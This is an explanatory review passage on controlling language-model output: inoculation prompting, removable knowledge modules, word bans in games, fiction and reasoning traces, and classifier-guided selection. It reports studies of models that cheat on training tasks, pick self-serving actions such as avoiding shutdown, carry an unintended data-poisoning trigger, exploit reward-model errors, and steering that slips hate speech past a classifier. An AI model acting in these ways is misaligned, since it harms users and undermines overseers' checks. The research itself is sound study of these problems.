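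In their experiments, the plain instruction led to dangerous advice less often than the quarantine token did, and to a similar amount of broader misbehaviour. The token had no consistent effect on the model with 30 billion parameters. On the model with 550 billion, it reduced broader misbehaviour but made little difference to dangerous advice.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in the broad misbehaviour that can develop when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. The paper also lists the method's drawbacks. It works poorly if the model can't or won't show the unwanted behaviour on request, it can suppress wanted behaviour, and it often makes the unwanted behaviour depend on the prompt instead of removing it.

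Dubiński and colleagues found the same after finetuning on insecure code. They also finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The subject of fish had acted as a control label that nobody had added, and a developer cannot block such a label by banning special tokens.

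With inoculation prompting, this kind of misbehaviour was less common when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but it didn't disappear. It is hard to tell from reading prompts which ones will bring it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that comparing the model's internal states predicts this better than comparing the prompts' wording.

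Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. They train this adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, then keep it attached with its weights fixed while a second adapter learns the task. They remove the first adapter before using the model. This worked for hate speech, where inoculation prompting failed because the model refused to follow the instruction. The basic version also produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers. However, it preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and results varied so much across the nine experiments that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

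### A special token for good character

A special token can also stand for good behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment with 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new token. The researchers added the stories late in the training of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, then told the model that it was this character. They tested it on scenarios in which an AI system has to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would serve its interests, such as avoiding shutdown.

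A standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the special token chose it less often. A much simpler method, adding documents that describe AI systems choosing the aligned action, lowered the rate to 9%. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. They covered the same scenarios as the test, which might explain the advantage, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. The researchers suggest that the special-token stories contained too little about the character's behaviour, since much of each story was plot and setting. The stories and the documents also differ in subject and style, so the experiment doesn't show whether a special token teaches good behaviour less well than the name "AI" does.

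### Modules that can be switched off

Labels can also determine where in the network a model stores what it learns. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each layer of a network for each category of sensitive knowledge. When the model trains on text labelled as virology, it predicts the next token using the general part of the network and the virology modules. The training step then changes mainly the virology modules, and sometimes leaves the general part untouched. A developer can delete these modules before releasing the model. In this method the label isn't part of the text, so the model never learns to write it and a prompt can't supply it.

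The tests used models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge almost as well as leaving texts on that subject out of training, and finetuning on similar texts did not easily restore it. Another method removes knowledge from a model that is already trained, but finetuning restored most of what it removed. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of knowledge, while filtering the training texts would take 16 runs to produce the same combinations.

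The method also works when some labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering then left the unlabelled sensitive texts in the training set, and the model learned from them as usual. Their method also trained on unlabelled text, but with all the modules active. Most of what the model learned about virology from such texts still ended up in the virology module, perhaps because that module was already the most useful for predicting them. Deleting the module removed more of this knowledge than filtering did.

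These experiments measured how well the models predict text on a subject, not how often they comply with harmful requests or insult people. Knowledge of virology comes from specialised texts that developers can label by source, but a model can learn to insult people from almost any kind of conversation. The researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text, such as polite insults. They list such systematic errors as an open question, along with how to train a modular model to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models.

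## What models write when words are banned

Word bans, unlike control labels, can be used with any model, and a simple text search shows whether any banned words remain. But most meanings can be worded in many ways, so a text may contain no banned words and still express the banned meaning. Researchers have studied what models write in place of banned words in a party game, in fiction full of clichés, and in the written reasoning of models that check their own answers.

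### Playing Taboo

In the game Taboo, a player describes a target word so that others can guess it, without using a handful of obvious words printed on the card. The player wins by conveying the meaning without those words, which is what a developer who bans insults hopes to prevent. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two language models describe the target words on 194 Italian cards in up to 30 words each. The models were Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that can reason in writing before it answers.

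The researchers compared four ways of keeping the forbidden words out:

- Prompting: the request lists the forbidden words and also rules out words with the same root.
- Stem ban: before generation starts, a program bans every token that begins with the stem of a forbidden word, or that could itself begin such a stem.
- Backtracking: the program waits until the model has finished a word. If the word's stem is on the list, the program returns to the start of the word and blocks the token that began it, at that position only.
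- Steering: the program uses a sparse autoencoder to find an internal feature for each forbidden word, then pushes the network's state away from those features.

A description complied if it contained no forbidden word, no related form of one, and not the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
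| Prompting | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Stem ban | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | – | – |

Under the two bans, nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target word. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did this in 17.5% of its descriptions under each ban, while Gemma did so in 1.5% under the stem ban and 3.6% under backtracking. Neither the bans nor the prompts ruled out the target word, and the researchers did not test why gpt-oss-20b used it so much more often. Part of the difference existed without any restriction, when gpt-oss-20b gave the word away 12.9% of the time and Gemma 1.5%. A ban also shifts probability from the forbidden words to those still allowed, including the target word. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave the word away 4.1% of the time without restriction, 7.7% under the stem ban and 12.4% under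 backtracking. Prompting lowered the rate to 2.1%, perhaps because a list of forbidden hints implies that the target word is forbidden too.

To test whether the meaning survived, the researchers asked eight people to guess the target words from the models' descriptions. They guessed correctly for 38% of the descriptions written under bans, 31% under steering and 23% under prompting. Each figure is based on only about 30 to 65 descriptions, so the order could be chance. People guessed 85% of the words that other people had carefully described in writing, so the models' descriptions lost a lot of the meaning, but the bans didn't remove the concept.

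Language models were much worse than people at guessing the target word. Gemma almost never ranked the word's first token as most likely. When it guessed from its own descriptions, that token was among its ten most likely answers 24.7% of the time with no restriction, about 17% under the bans, 21.1% under steering and 11.3% under prompting. Guesses by gpt-oss-20b were even worse. A developer who used one of these models to check whether a concept had disappeared would often conclude that it had when a person could still recognise it.

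Some descriptions complied without being any better. Under steering, 45% of the descriptions in the human test slipped into another language, mostly English, French or Spanish, compared with 6% under bans. The program that checked for violations looked for Italian words, so it could miss foreign ones, and the true compliance rate for steering may be below 55.7%. Other descriptions complied because they had lost the meaning altogether. Gemma described semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin under steering, and as a small drop of liquid, often salty, under a ban.

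The stem ban also blocked a lot of harmless text. One card forbids the exclamation "per la miseria", and the program treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words. It banned 2,171 tokens for that card alone. Backtracking left both words available because it compared only finished words with the list.

### Neighbouring forms and new clichés

Matching word stems closes one gap in a list of banned words. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) studies such gaps and compares bans applied while a translation system generates text with bans taught in training. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jon and colleagues found models can get around a ban by changing the spelling slightly or using a closely related form of the word. Jon and colleagues also tried simple remedies that reduce the problem.

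Paech and colleagues set out to remove "slop", the words and phrases that language models overuse. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text. The three words "voice trembling slightly" appeared together 731 times as often as in human writing.

Many of these expressions are hard to ban because they consist of several tokens. If a model's vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with it. Blocking only the last token, as vLLM does, leaves those words available, but by then the model has already written "cat", possibly in a sentence where only "catatonic" made sense.

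The Antislop sampler avoids both problems by going back:

1. It stores the model's probabilities at every step and searches the text for listed expressions as the model writes.
2. When it finds one, it returns to the position of the expression's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It draws again, considering only tokens that are at least a set fraction as probable as the most probable one.

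At full strength, the factor is one in ten billion, which amounts to a ban, while lower strengths only penalize the listed expressions. Suppose a user asks for an essay on weaving tapestries, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s$ at 0.2, the sampler cuts the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural". If the cutoff in the fourth step is one tenth, "Mural" drops out and the user gets an essay about tapestries. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed expressions from ordinary stories but still allowed them when a prompt required them.

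Paech and colleagues tested lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned expressions on Gemma-3-12B, with GPT-5 grading the writing. At full strength, the sampler removed every listed expression, and the grade rose slightly. With 8,000 expressions, banning tokens in the usual way made the text repetitive, misspelt and incoherent, and the grade fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Going back to correct banned expressions reduced the text the sampler produced per second by 69% with a list of 1,000 expressions and by 96% with 8,000. The researchers regard lists of this size as a stress test, and part of the delay comes from software that checks the text only after each chunk. They also used the sampler's corrections to train the model to avoid the expressions while writing at normal speed. This training removed 83% to 92% of them with almost no loss of quality.

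#### Whether the style went too

The figure of 100% covers only the expressions on the list. In one training example, the model has written "Princess" and is about to add "Elara", and the replacements are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". These may not satisfy a reader who is tired of stock fantasy names. The researchers evidently expected some substitution, since by default their program makes a new list after the first round of bans and adds any newly overused expressions. According to a comment in the program's settings, further rounds catch slop that emerges after the first ban.

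Some evidence suggests a broader change. Paech and colleagues made a new list of the words and phrases that the trained Gemma overused, and compared it with similar lists for many other models and a few human authors. The trained model's list was closer to the human authors' lists than any other model's was. The new list could include any expression, so the model had not simply replaced each cliché with another equally conspicuous one.

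This comparison still only counts words. GPT-5 graded the stories on grammar, coherence, repetition and overall quality, but not on how machine-like they sound. The researchers leave tests with human readers and AI-text detectors to future work. They also used search patterns to remove every sentence of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of another model, Qwen3-4B. The count would be zero even if the model made the same empty contrast in a sentence that the patterns don't match.

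### Banning "wait"

The clichés that Paech and colleagues want to remove are themselves the unwanted behaviour, but other words only accompany a behaviour, as a control label does. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before rechecking a step. These checks can catch errors, but they also produce thousands of tokens that confirm what the model had already worked out. Several groups have therefore banned these words to shorten the reasoning.

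Banning the word "wait" may not stop a reasoning model from checking its work. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model just before it writes "wait". From 32,768 internal features, they selected the 50 that raised the word's probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Strengthening some of these features made the model start again from an earlier step, express doubt or look for another solution. Strengthening three features that make "wait" less likely lengthened its answers to 100 mathematics problems by 21% to 39%, with little effect on accuracy. Strong steering can disrupt a model in other ways, so some of the extra length may not be checking. But the network forms this internal state before a program applies any ban, so banning "wait" doesn't change that state.

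#### A broad ban

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "check", "verify" and "maybe". They chose words that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, often used when solving competition problems. For each model they tested, they banned every token containing one of these words, except unrelated tokens such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

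The main tests used problems from three American mathematics competitions: 40 from AMC 2023 and 30 each from the harder AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table gives accuracy without and with the ban, and the change in length in brackets. The first three models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The last three are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models.

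| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91% → 96% (−30%) | 73% → 71% (−16%) | 67% → 68% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90% → 96% (−29%) | 70% → 69% (−26%) | 59% → 63% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 98% → 97% (−13%) | 81% → 83% (−16%) | 67% → 64% (−14%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% → 96% (−29%) | 79% → 73% (−23%) | 78% → 61% (−18%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% → 95% (−38%) | 77% → 73% (−22%) | 75% → 60% (−15%) |
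| Qwen3-4B | 94% → 96% (−44%) | 70% → 65% (−23%) | 70% → 57% (−32%) |

The first three models wrote much less and did about as well as before. The distilled models did worse on the harder problems, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these models depend more on the banned words to organise their reasoning. Outside mathematics, even Qwen3-32B became less accurate, falling from 69% to 63% on difficult science questions. On questions about images, Kimi-VL wrote about half as much and its accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points on average.

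The ban made checking rarer but didn't end it. In a printed example, Qwen3-32B solves two equations and then writes "Hold on, before finalizing answer, let me confirm". After testing its solution in both equations, it writes "BUT hold on" and looks for a missed case. It then writes "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH" and solves the whole problem again by another method. "But" and "alternative" were both on the list, but the all-caps versions are presumably made up of different tokens, which the ban missed.

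In a second example, the model QvQ-72B-Preview replaced banned English words with translations. It put the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word "otros" ("other") into otherwise English sentences.

In that example, however, the checking itself disappeared. The question was how the energy of a pendulum changes when somebody adds an object to an experiment. Without the ban, the model wrote 2,119 tokens, in which it considered several possibilities, revised its conclusion and compared the answer options. With the ban, it wrote 445 tokens, mostly describing the video, and then gave the same answer. Wang and colleagues present this as more direct reasoning, but the model also left out the argument needed to support its answer. They did not count how many of the outputs overall still contained checking.

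#### Banning only a hesitant "wait"

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) focus on checks that merely confirm a step that was already right. They used another language model to identify such checks and found that their opening words tend to be less probable than those of other checks. Their program therefore bans "wait" only when its probability is below a threshold, such as 0.7.

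The table shows average results on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and two easier sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and GSM8K. The R1-Distill models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

| Model | Threshold | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.9 | 64.9% → 64.2% | 8,238 → 6,694 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.7 | 81.3% → 82.0% | 6,418 → 5,497 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.7 | 88.2% → 88.2% | 5,332 → 4,736 |
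| QwQ-32B | 0.7 | 92.2% → 92.1% | 6,804 → 6,187 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 92.5% → 91.9% | 6,684 → 6,126 |

The outputs became 8% to 19% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. These results use the thresholds that looked best for each model on the same problems, so they slightly overstate the benefit. With the smallest model, the researchers also banned "alternatively" and "but". A threshold of 0.5 for all three words shortened the output by 31% and left accuracy at 64.6%, while a threshold of 0.9 shortened it by 44% and lowered accuracy to 62.4%.

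To see what a model might write in place of "wait", Liu and colleagues also took a text in which the model had written the word twice and generated several new continuations from each of those points. At the first point, the model checked its work every time, with openings such as "Let me double-check" or "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". At the second, three of the four continuations just stated the result. A ban on "wait" would therefore change the wording in the first case and could prevent a check in the second. Bans on refusal labels showed a similar pattern, with the largest effect where the rest of the prompt left the decision open. Liu and colleagues argue from such samples and don't measure how many checks remained after the ban.

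#### Judging the text instead of counting the word

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) measures what models write when certain words are banned. The study used the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen models and a list of about 30 words that often begin a check of the model's own reasoning. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", but also "I", "we", "let" and "using". In one condition a program banned the words, and in the other the prompt told the model to avoid them and write in formal, objective language.

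The tests were BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), and AIME 2024 and GSM8K (mathematics problems). The table shows accuracy with one answer per question.

| Test | 1.5B: no suppression | 1.5B: instruction | 1.5B: ban | 7B: no suppression | 7B: instruction | 7B: ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 33.1% | 28.5% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
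| MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 38.7% | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 87.7% | 89.5% |

Banning the reflection words improved the larger model's accuracy on three of the four tests. Banning unrelated words, such as "near", "large" and "simple", produced lower scores on every test than banning the reflection words, so the gain didn't come from disturbing the text in general.

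The researchers then had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each answer contained any checking or revision. The ban removed the listed words, but a large share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers still contained checks. On GSM8K, almost every answer that had contained a check still contained one under the ban. In one of these answers, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding. Rereading the problem" and corrects its solution.

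On GSM8K, the instruction reduced checking more than the ban did, and many answers that had contained checks no longer had any. But it did not reliably remove the words, and on MMLU-Pro it made "wait" more frequent. Judged only by how often the word appeared, the ban would look like a complete success and the instruction a failure. These results depend on an AI judge, which may have its own biases, but the checking is obvious in the printed example.

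#### Why the results conflict

All three groups tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The ban lowered accuracy from 34.7% to 26.7% for Wang and colleagues, but raised it from 50.8% to 53.3% for Liu and colleagues, at a threshold of 0.7, and from 21.6% to 23.4% for Yu and colleagues.

Without a ban, the same model solved between 22% and 51% of the same problems depending on the study, so the rest of the set-up mattered more than the ban. The token limit explains much of this difference. Yu and colleagues stopped every answer after 4,096 tokens, while the other two groups allowed about 32,000. When Liu and colleagues let the model finish, it used an average of 13,782 tokens per problem. Under the lower limit, many answers must have been cut off before reaching a result, and a ban that shortens the reasoning can raise accuracy because more answers fit. The limit may also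 have contributed to Yu and colleagues' largest gains, which came when they counted a problem as solved if any of 16 answers was right.

Chance also affects these results. With 30 problems and five runs, a drop of 8 percentage points means 12 fewer correct answers out of 150. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, all five distilled models lost between 9 and 17 points on AIME 2025, which is unlikely to be luck. A broad ban probably harms distilled models on hard problems when they have room to finish their answers. Liu and colleagues' ban is milder because it covers one word and allows it when the model is confident.

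How easily a model can keep checking its work also depends on which words are banned. Yu and colleagues banned "wait" and "I" but left "check", "verify", "but" and "however" available as easy substitutes. Wang and colleagues banned those four words, and their models used "hold on", "confirm" and words in other languages instead.

Unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether checking has stopped, since the checks may have continued in other words or been useless in the first place. The shorter outputs suggest that some checks did disappear, but most of the reasoning clearly remained. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 67% to 64% under the word ban, but to 20% when Wang and colleagues used a prompt that made it skip its written reasoning.

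### Telling a model not to mention something

An instruction not to use a word suppresses it in a different way from a ban during decoding. Psychologists know that people who are told not to think about a white bear may think about it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and 136 writing tasks such as describing an arctic environment. Each task came in five versions:

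- with no further instruction
- with a request to include the concept
- with an instruction not to mention it
- with an instruction not to mention or allude to something matching a description of it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions"
- with an instruction not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers

The model named the concept in 48% of its texts when asked to include it, in 10% when given no further instruction, and in none when forbidden to. The last figure may overstate how well the model complied, because the researchers left out of their suppression analyses any text that named a forbidden concept.

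Linear probes could still detect the forbidden concept in the network's internal state. When the probes used the whole text, their average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was up to 0.63 higher with the instruction than without it. When they used only the last token, the difference peaked at 0.28 in an early layer and faded in later ones. Two other models gave similar results with the indirect instruction.

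Texts written under an instruction to avoid a concept were also slightly closer in meaning to that concept than texts written without the instruction, by 0.012 on a similarity measure (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The full white bear effect didn't appear, since overall the probes' scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept.

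These results don't apply directly to bans during decoding, because the instruction puts the concept into the model's context. "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", and a probe that averages over the whole text also measures the network's response to those words. The indirect instruction omits the name but still describes the animal, so the network very likely represents a bear when it processes either instruction.

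A ban during decoding adds nothing to the prompt and has no effect until the program blocks a token that the model would otherwise have chosen. After that, it can make the concept behind the banned word more prominent only by changing the words that follow. The ban also doesn't remove the concept from the model's internal state, which forms before the ban applies. If "bear" is banned and the prompt calls for an arctic scene, a probe of that state should detect the bear as strongly or as weakly as it would without the ban.

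The finding about drift in meaning doesn't apply to word bans either. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared a prompt that mentions the bear with one that doesn't. Measuring drift under a ban would require comparing texts from the same prompt with and without the ban, and some of the texts without it would name the bear. The ban could then make the average text less similar to the concept, even if synonyms and allusions became more common.

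An instruction is part of the context, so it can affect what the model writes from the first word onward. That may be why the instruction removed more checking than the ban did in the GSM8K test, and why the Taboo words were harder to guess from descriptions written under prompting than from those written under bans. Being harder to guess was a disadvantage in the game, since the prompt also asked the model to help somebody guess the word.

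## When the classifier's score falls and the behaviour remains

An attribute classifier can recognise insults that aren't on any list of banned words, so using one to steer text generation should let through fewer substitute insults than a word ban does. But every classifier makes mistakes, and a program that selects text with good scores also selects insults that the classifier wrongly rates as harmless.

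### How selection finds the errors

The simplest way to select by score is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N texts and a program keeps the one with the best score. In this invented example, the model is answering an angry customer. Open insults make up 40% of its replies, and the classifier gives them a toxicity score of 0.9. Another 59% are civil and score 0.05. The last 1% are insults in courteous language, which the classifier fails to detect and scores at 0.01.

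The program returns an open insult only if all N replies are open insults, which has probability $0.4^N$. It returns a polite insult whenever at least one reply is a polite insult, which has probability $1-0.99^N$.

| Replies drawn | Open insults | Polite insults | All insults | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 0.390 |
| 2 | 16.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 0.185 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 0.057 |
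| 16 | 0.0% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 0.044 |
| 64 | 0.0% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 0.031 |

The average score improves with every increase in N, but the share of insults is lowest when N is five. When N is 64, the customer is more likely to receive an insult than without any selection. Steering with a power of the classifier's score has the same effect. Applying the 30th power, GeDi's recommended setting, to these finished replies would result in 5.5% polite insults, and applying the 100th power would result in 51%.

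Strong selection increases the share of insults only when missed insults score better than civil replies, as they do here. If both had the same score, the program would choose between them at random, and the share of insults would settle at 1 in 60, or 1.7%.

### Where quality starts to fall

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured a similar rise and fall on questions with a single correct answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model, which rates the quality of answers, chose one. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, and then the accuracy at 512.

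| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

In one printed example, the reward model's favourite among 1,000 answers was a long, step-by-step solution with the wrong result. The researchers' remedy is a penalty on unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers by Llama. Its predictions get worse when an answer is unusual, so the program subtracts the prediction error from the reward:

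$$\text{adjusted score} = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, $T$ is the reward model's internal state, $P$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, combining the reward and the penalty worked best. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better alone, so adding the reward model's ratings made the choice of answer worse.

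The same penalty could reduce polite insults if the model rarely writes them, but not if it writes them often. The penalty might also apply to harmless text in an uncommon dialect.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the decline by comparing it to an auction. The highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value, and the text with the highest score is often one that the reward model has overrated. If $r(u)$ is the true quality of texts at percentile $u$ of the score, the average true quality with $n$ draws is

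$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ selection depends more on the texts with the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt. In one version, the score matched true quality except in the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. The selected answer comes from that 5% in 64% of cases with 20 draws and 92% with 50. With about 50 draws or more, a rule that favoured high scores less strongly achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-$n$.

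The gentler rule picks one of the $n$ texts at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the score has no influence, and at very large values the rule becomes best-of-N. The researchers also describe a way to find the best $\lambda$ or $n$, but it needs a sample of texts with true ratings, which a larger reward model supplied in their more realistic experiment. Someone who wants to limit the damage from a classifier's errors therefore first needs a better judge to rate at least a sample of texts.

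Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that $f(n)$ has at most one turning point, whatever the relation between score and quality. This holds if quality changes direction only once as the score rises, as in the example with the customer, but not in general. Suppose that texts are good if they score between the 40th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of a good text is 41% with one draw, 50% with two, 18% with 15 and 63% with 100, so it has two turning points.

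There is no general strength at which quality begins to fall, because it depends on how often the scorer is wrong and how highly it rates its mistakes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a bad case in which best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at least

$$\left(1-e^{-3}\right)\sqrt{\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{32}} \approx 0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures the reward model's error. Four times as many draws double this minimum loss. The remedy in that work keeps the selected texts close to the model's usual output. According to Yu and colleagues, this is too cautious in practice, because it also rules out unusual answers that really are better.

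As with PREADD, strong steering can damage text even when the method uses no separate classifier. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes a method that exaggerates the difference between a model's prediction and a weaker prediction by the same model. At a strength of 0.8, Ouro-1.4B's score fell by 8 percentage points on GSM8K and 10 on a programming test. At a strength of 1.0, the scores fell by 20 and 22 points.

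*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that choosing each token only by a score for human preference typically produces degenerate text, because the score is unreliable for improbable tokens. Its method therefore chooses only among tokens that are sufficiently probable under the model, much as DExperts does.

### Hate speech that the classifier misses

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used steering to produce classifier errors on purpose. They gave GPT-3 sentences that were hostile to a minority group but mostly contained no slurs or swear words, so that it would write more of the same. At the same time, they steered it towards text that HateBERT, a classifier of offensive language, considered harmless. Their beam search ranked the possible continuations by

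$$0.5\,\log p_{\text{model}} + 0.5\,\log p_{\text{harmless}}$$

This is the shared rule for steering with a classifier, and it weights both parts equally. A developer trying to detoxify a model and an attacker trying to get hate speech past a filter can run the same program.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary sampling on 62 toxic prompts and 63 harmless ones. For the harmless prompts, they reversed the steering to produce innocent sentences that HateBERT would flag. People then rated each sentence from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive).

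| Result | Ordinary sampling | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after toxic prompts | 3.75 | 2.97 |
| Toxic prompts that led to toxic text | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| Sentences that HateBERT misjudged, all prompts | 16.8% | 26.4% |

Steering made the text less hateful and harder to classify. The behaviour rate after toxic prompts fell by 27 percentage points, but two in five of the sentences generated were still toxic. The 26.4% in the last row combines missed hate speech with false alarms, so it isn't the share of hateful sentences that were missed. The difference in that row is only 12 sentences out of 125.

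Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to build a dataset of 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups, half intended to be toxic. About 98% of the sentences contain no word from a list of profanities, so banning those words would block almost none of the hateful sentences.

Training HateBERT on these sentences made it better at detecting such text. The researchers measured the probability that the classifier rates a random hateful sentence as more hateful than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ToxiGen's test set, this probability rose from 0.57 to 0.96. On three collections written by people, it rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66. A classifier can thus learn from errors that somebody has already found, but it improves much less on other hateful text.

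### Scores compared with human ratings

ToxiGen's prompts were requests for hate speech, which most users don't make. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) instead tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. One method was to filter the output. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, the filter returned the one with the lowest score.

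On non-toxic prompts, the filter reduced the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05. With stricter filtering of the training data as well, it fell to 0.01. Perspective API supplied these scores, and a separate classifier did the filtering.

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations from every version of the model. Their average toxicity ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did make the model less toxic. These ratings are better evidence than a score alone, but they cover only weak selection, with at most four continuations to choose from. The definition of toxicity also left out some harms, such as stereotypes that become visible only across many texts.

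After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. This is the opposite of missing an insult, because the score exaggerates how much toxicity remains. One would expect this if steering removes real insults faster than false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags 100 insults and 10 harmless texts. If steering removes 95 of the insults and none of the harmless texts, the share of flagged texts that are insults falls from 91% to 33%.

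Many of the false alarms mentioned minorities. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could therefore remove references to gay people without making the model's output less insulting.

### What disappears along with the insults

Welbl and colleagues measured this kind of damage by testing how well their models predict real text. The strictest filter, which removed 78% of the training documents, made the model's predictions worse for every group. They worsened more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English, a dialect spoken by many Black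 Americans, than for tweets in English closer to that of white Americans.

These losses came from filtering the training data, not from steering during decoding. With a filter on the output, the loss in prediction was small and similar for all groups. But Welbl and colleagues show that this test can barely detect the harm such a filter does. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the prediction loss per token for a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

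$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

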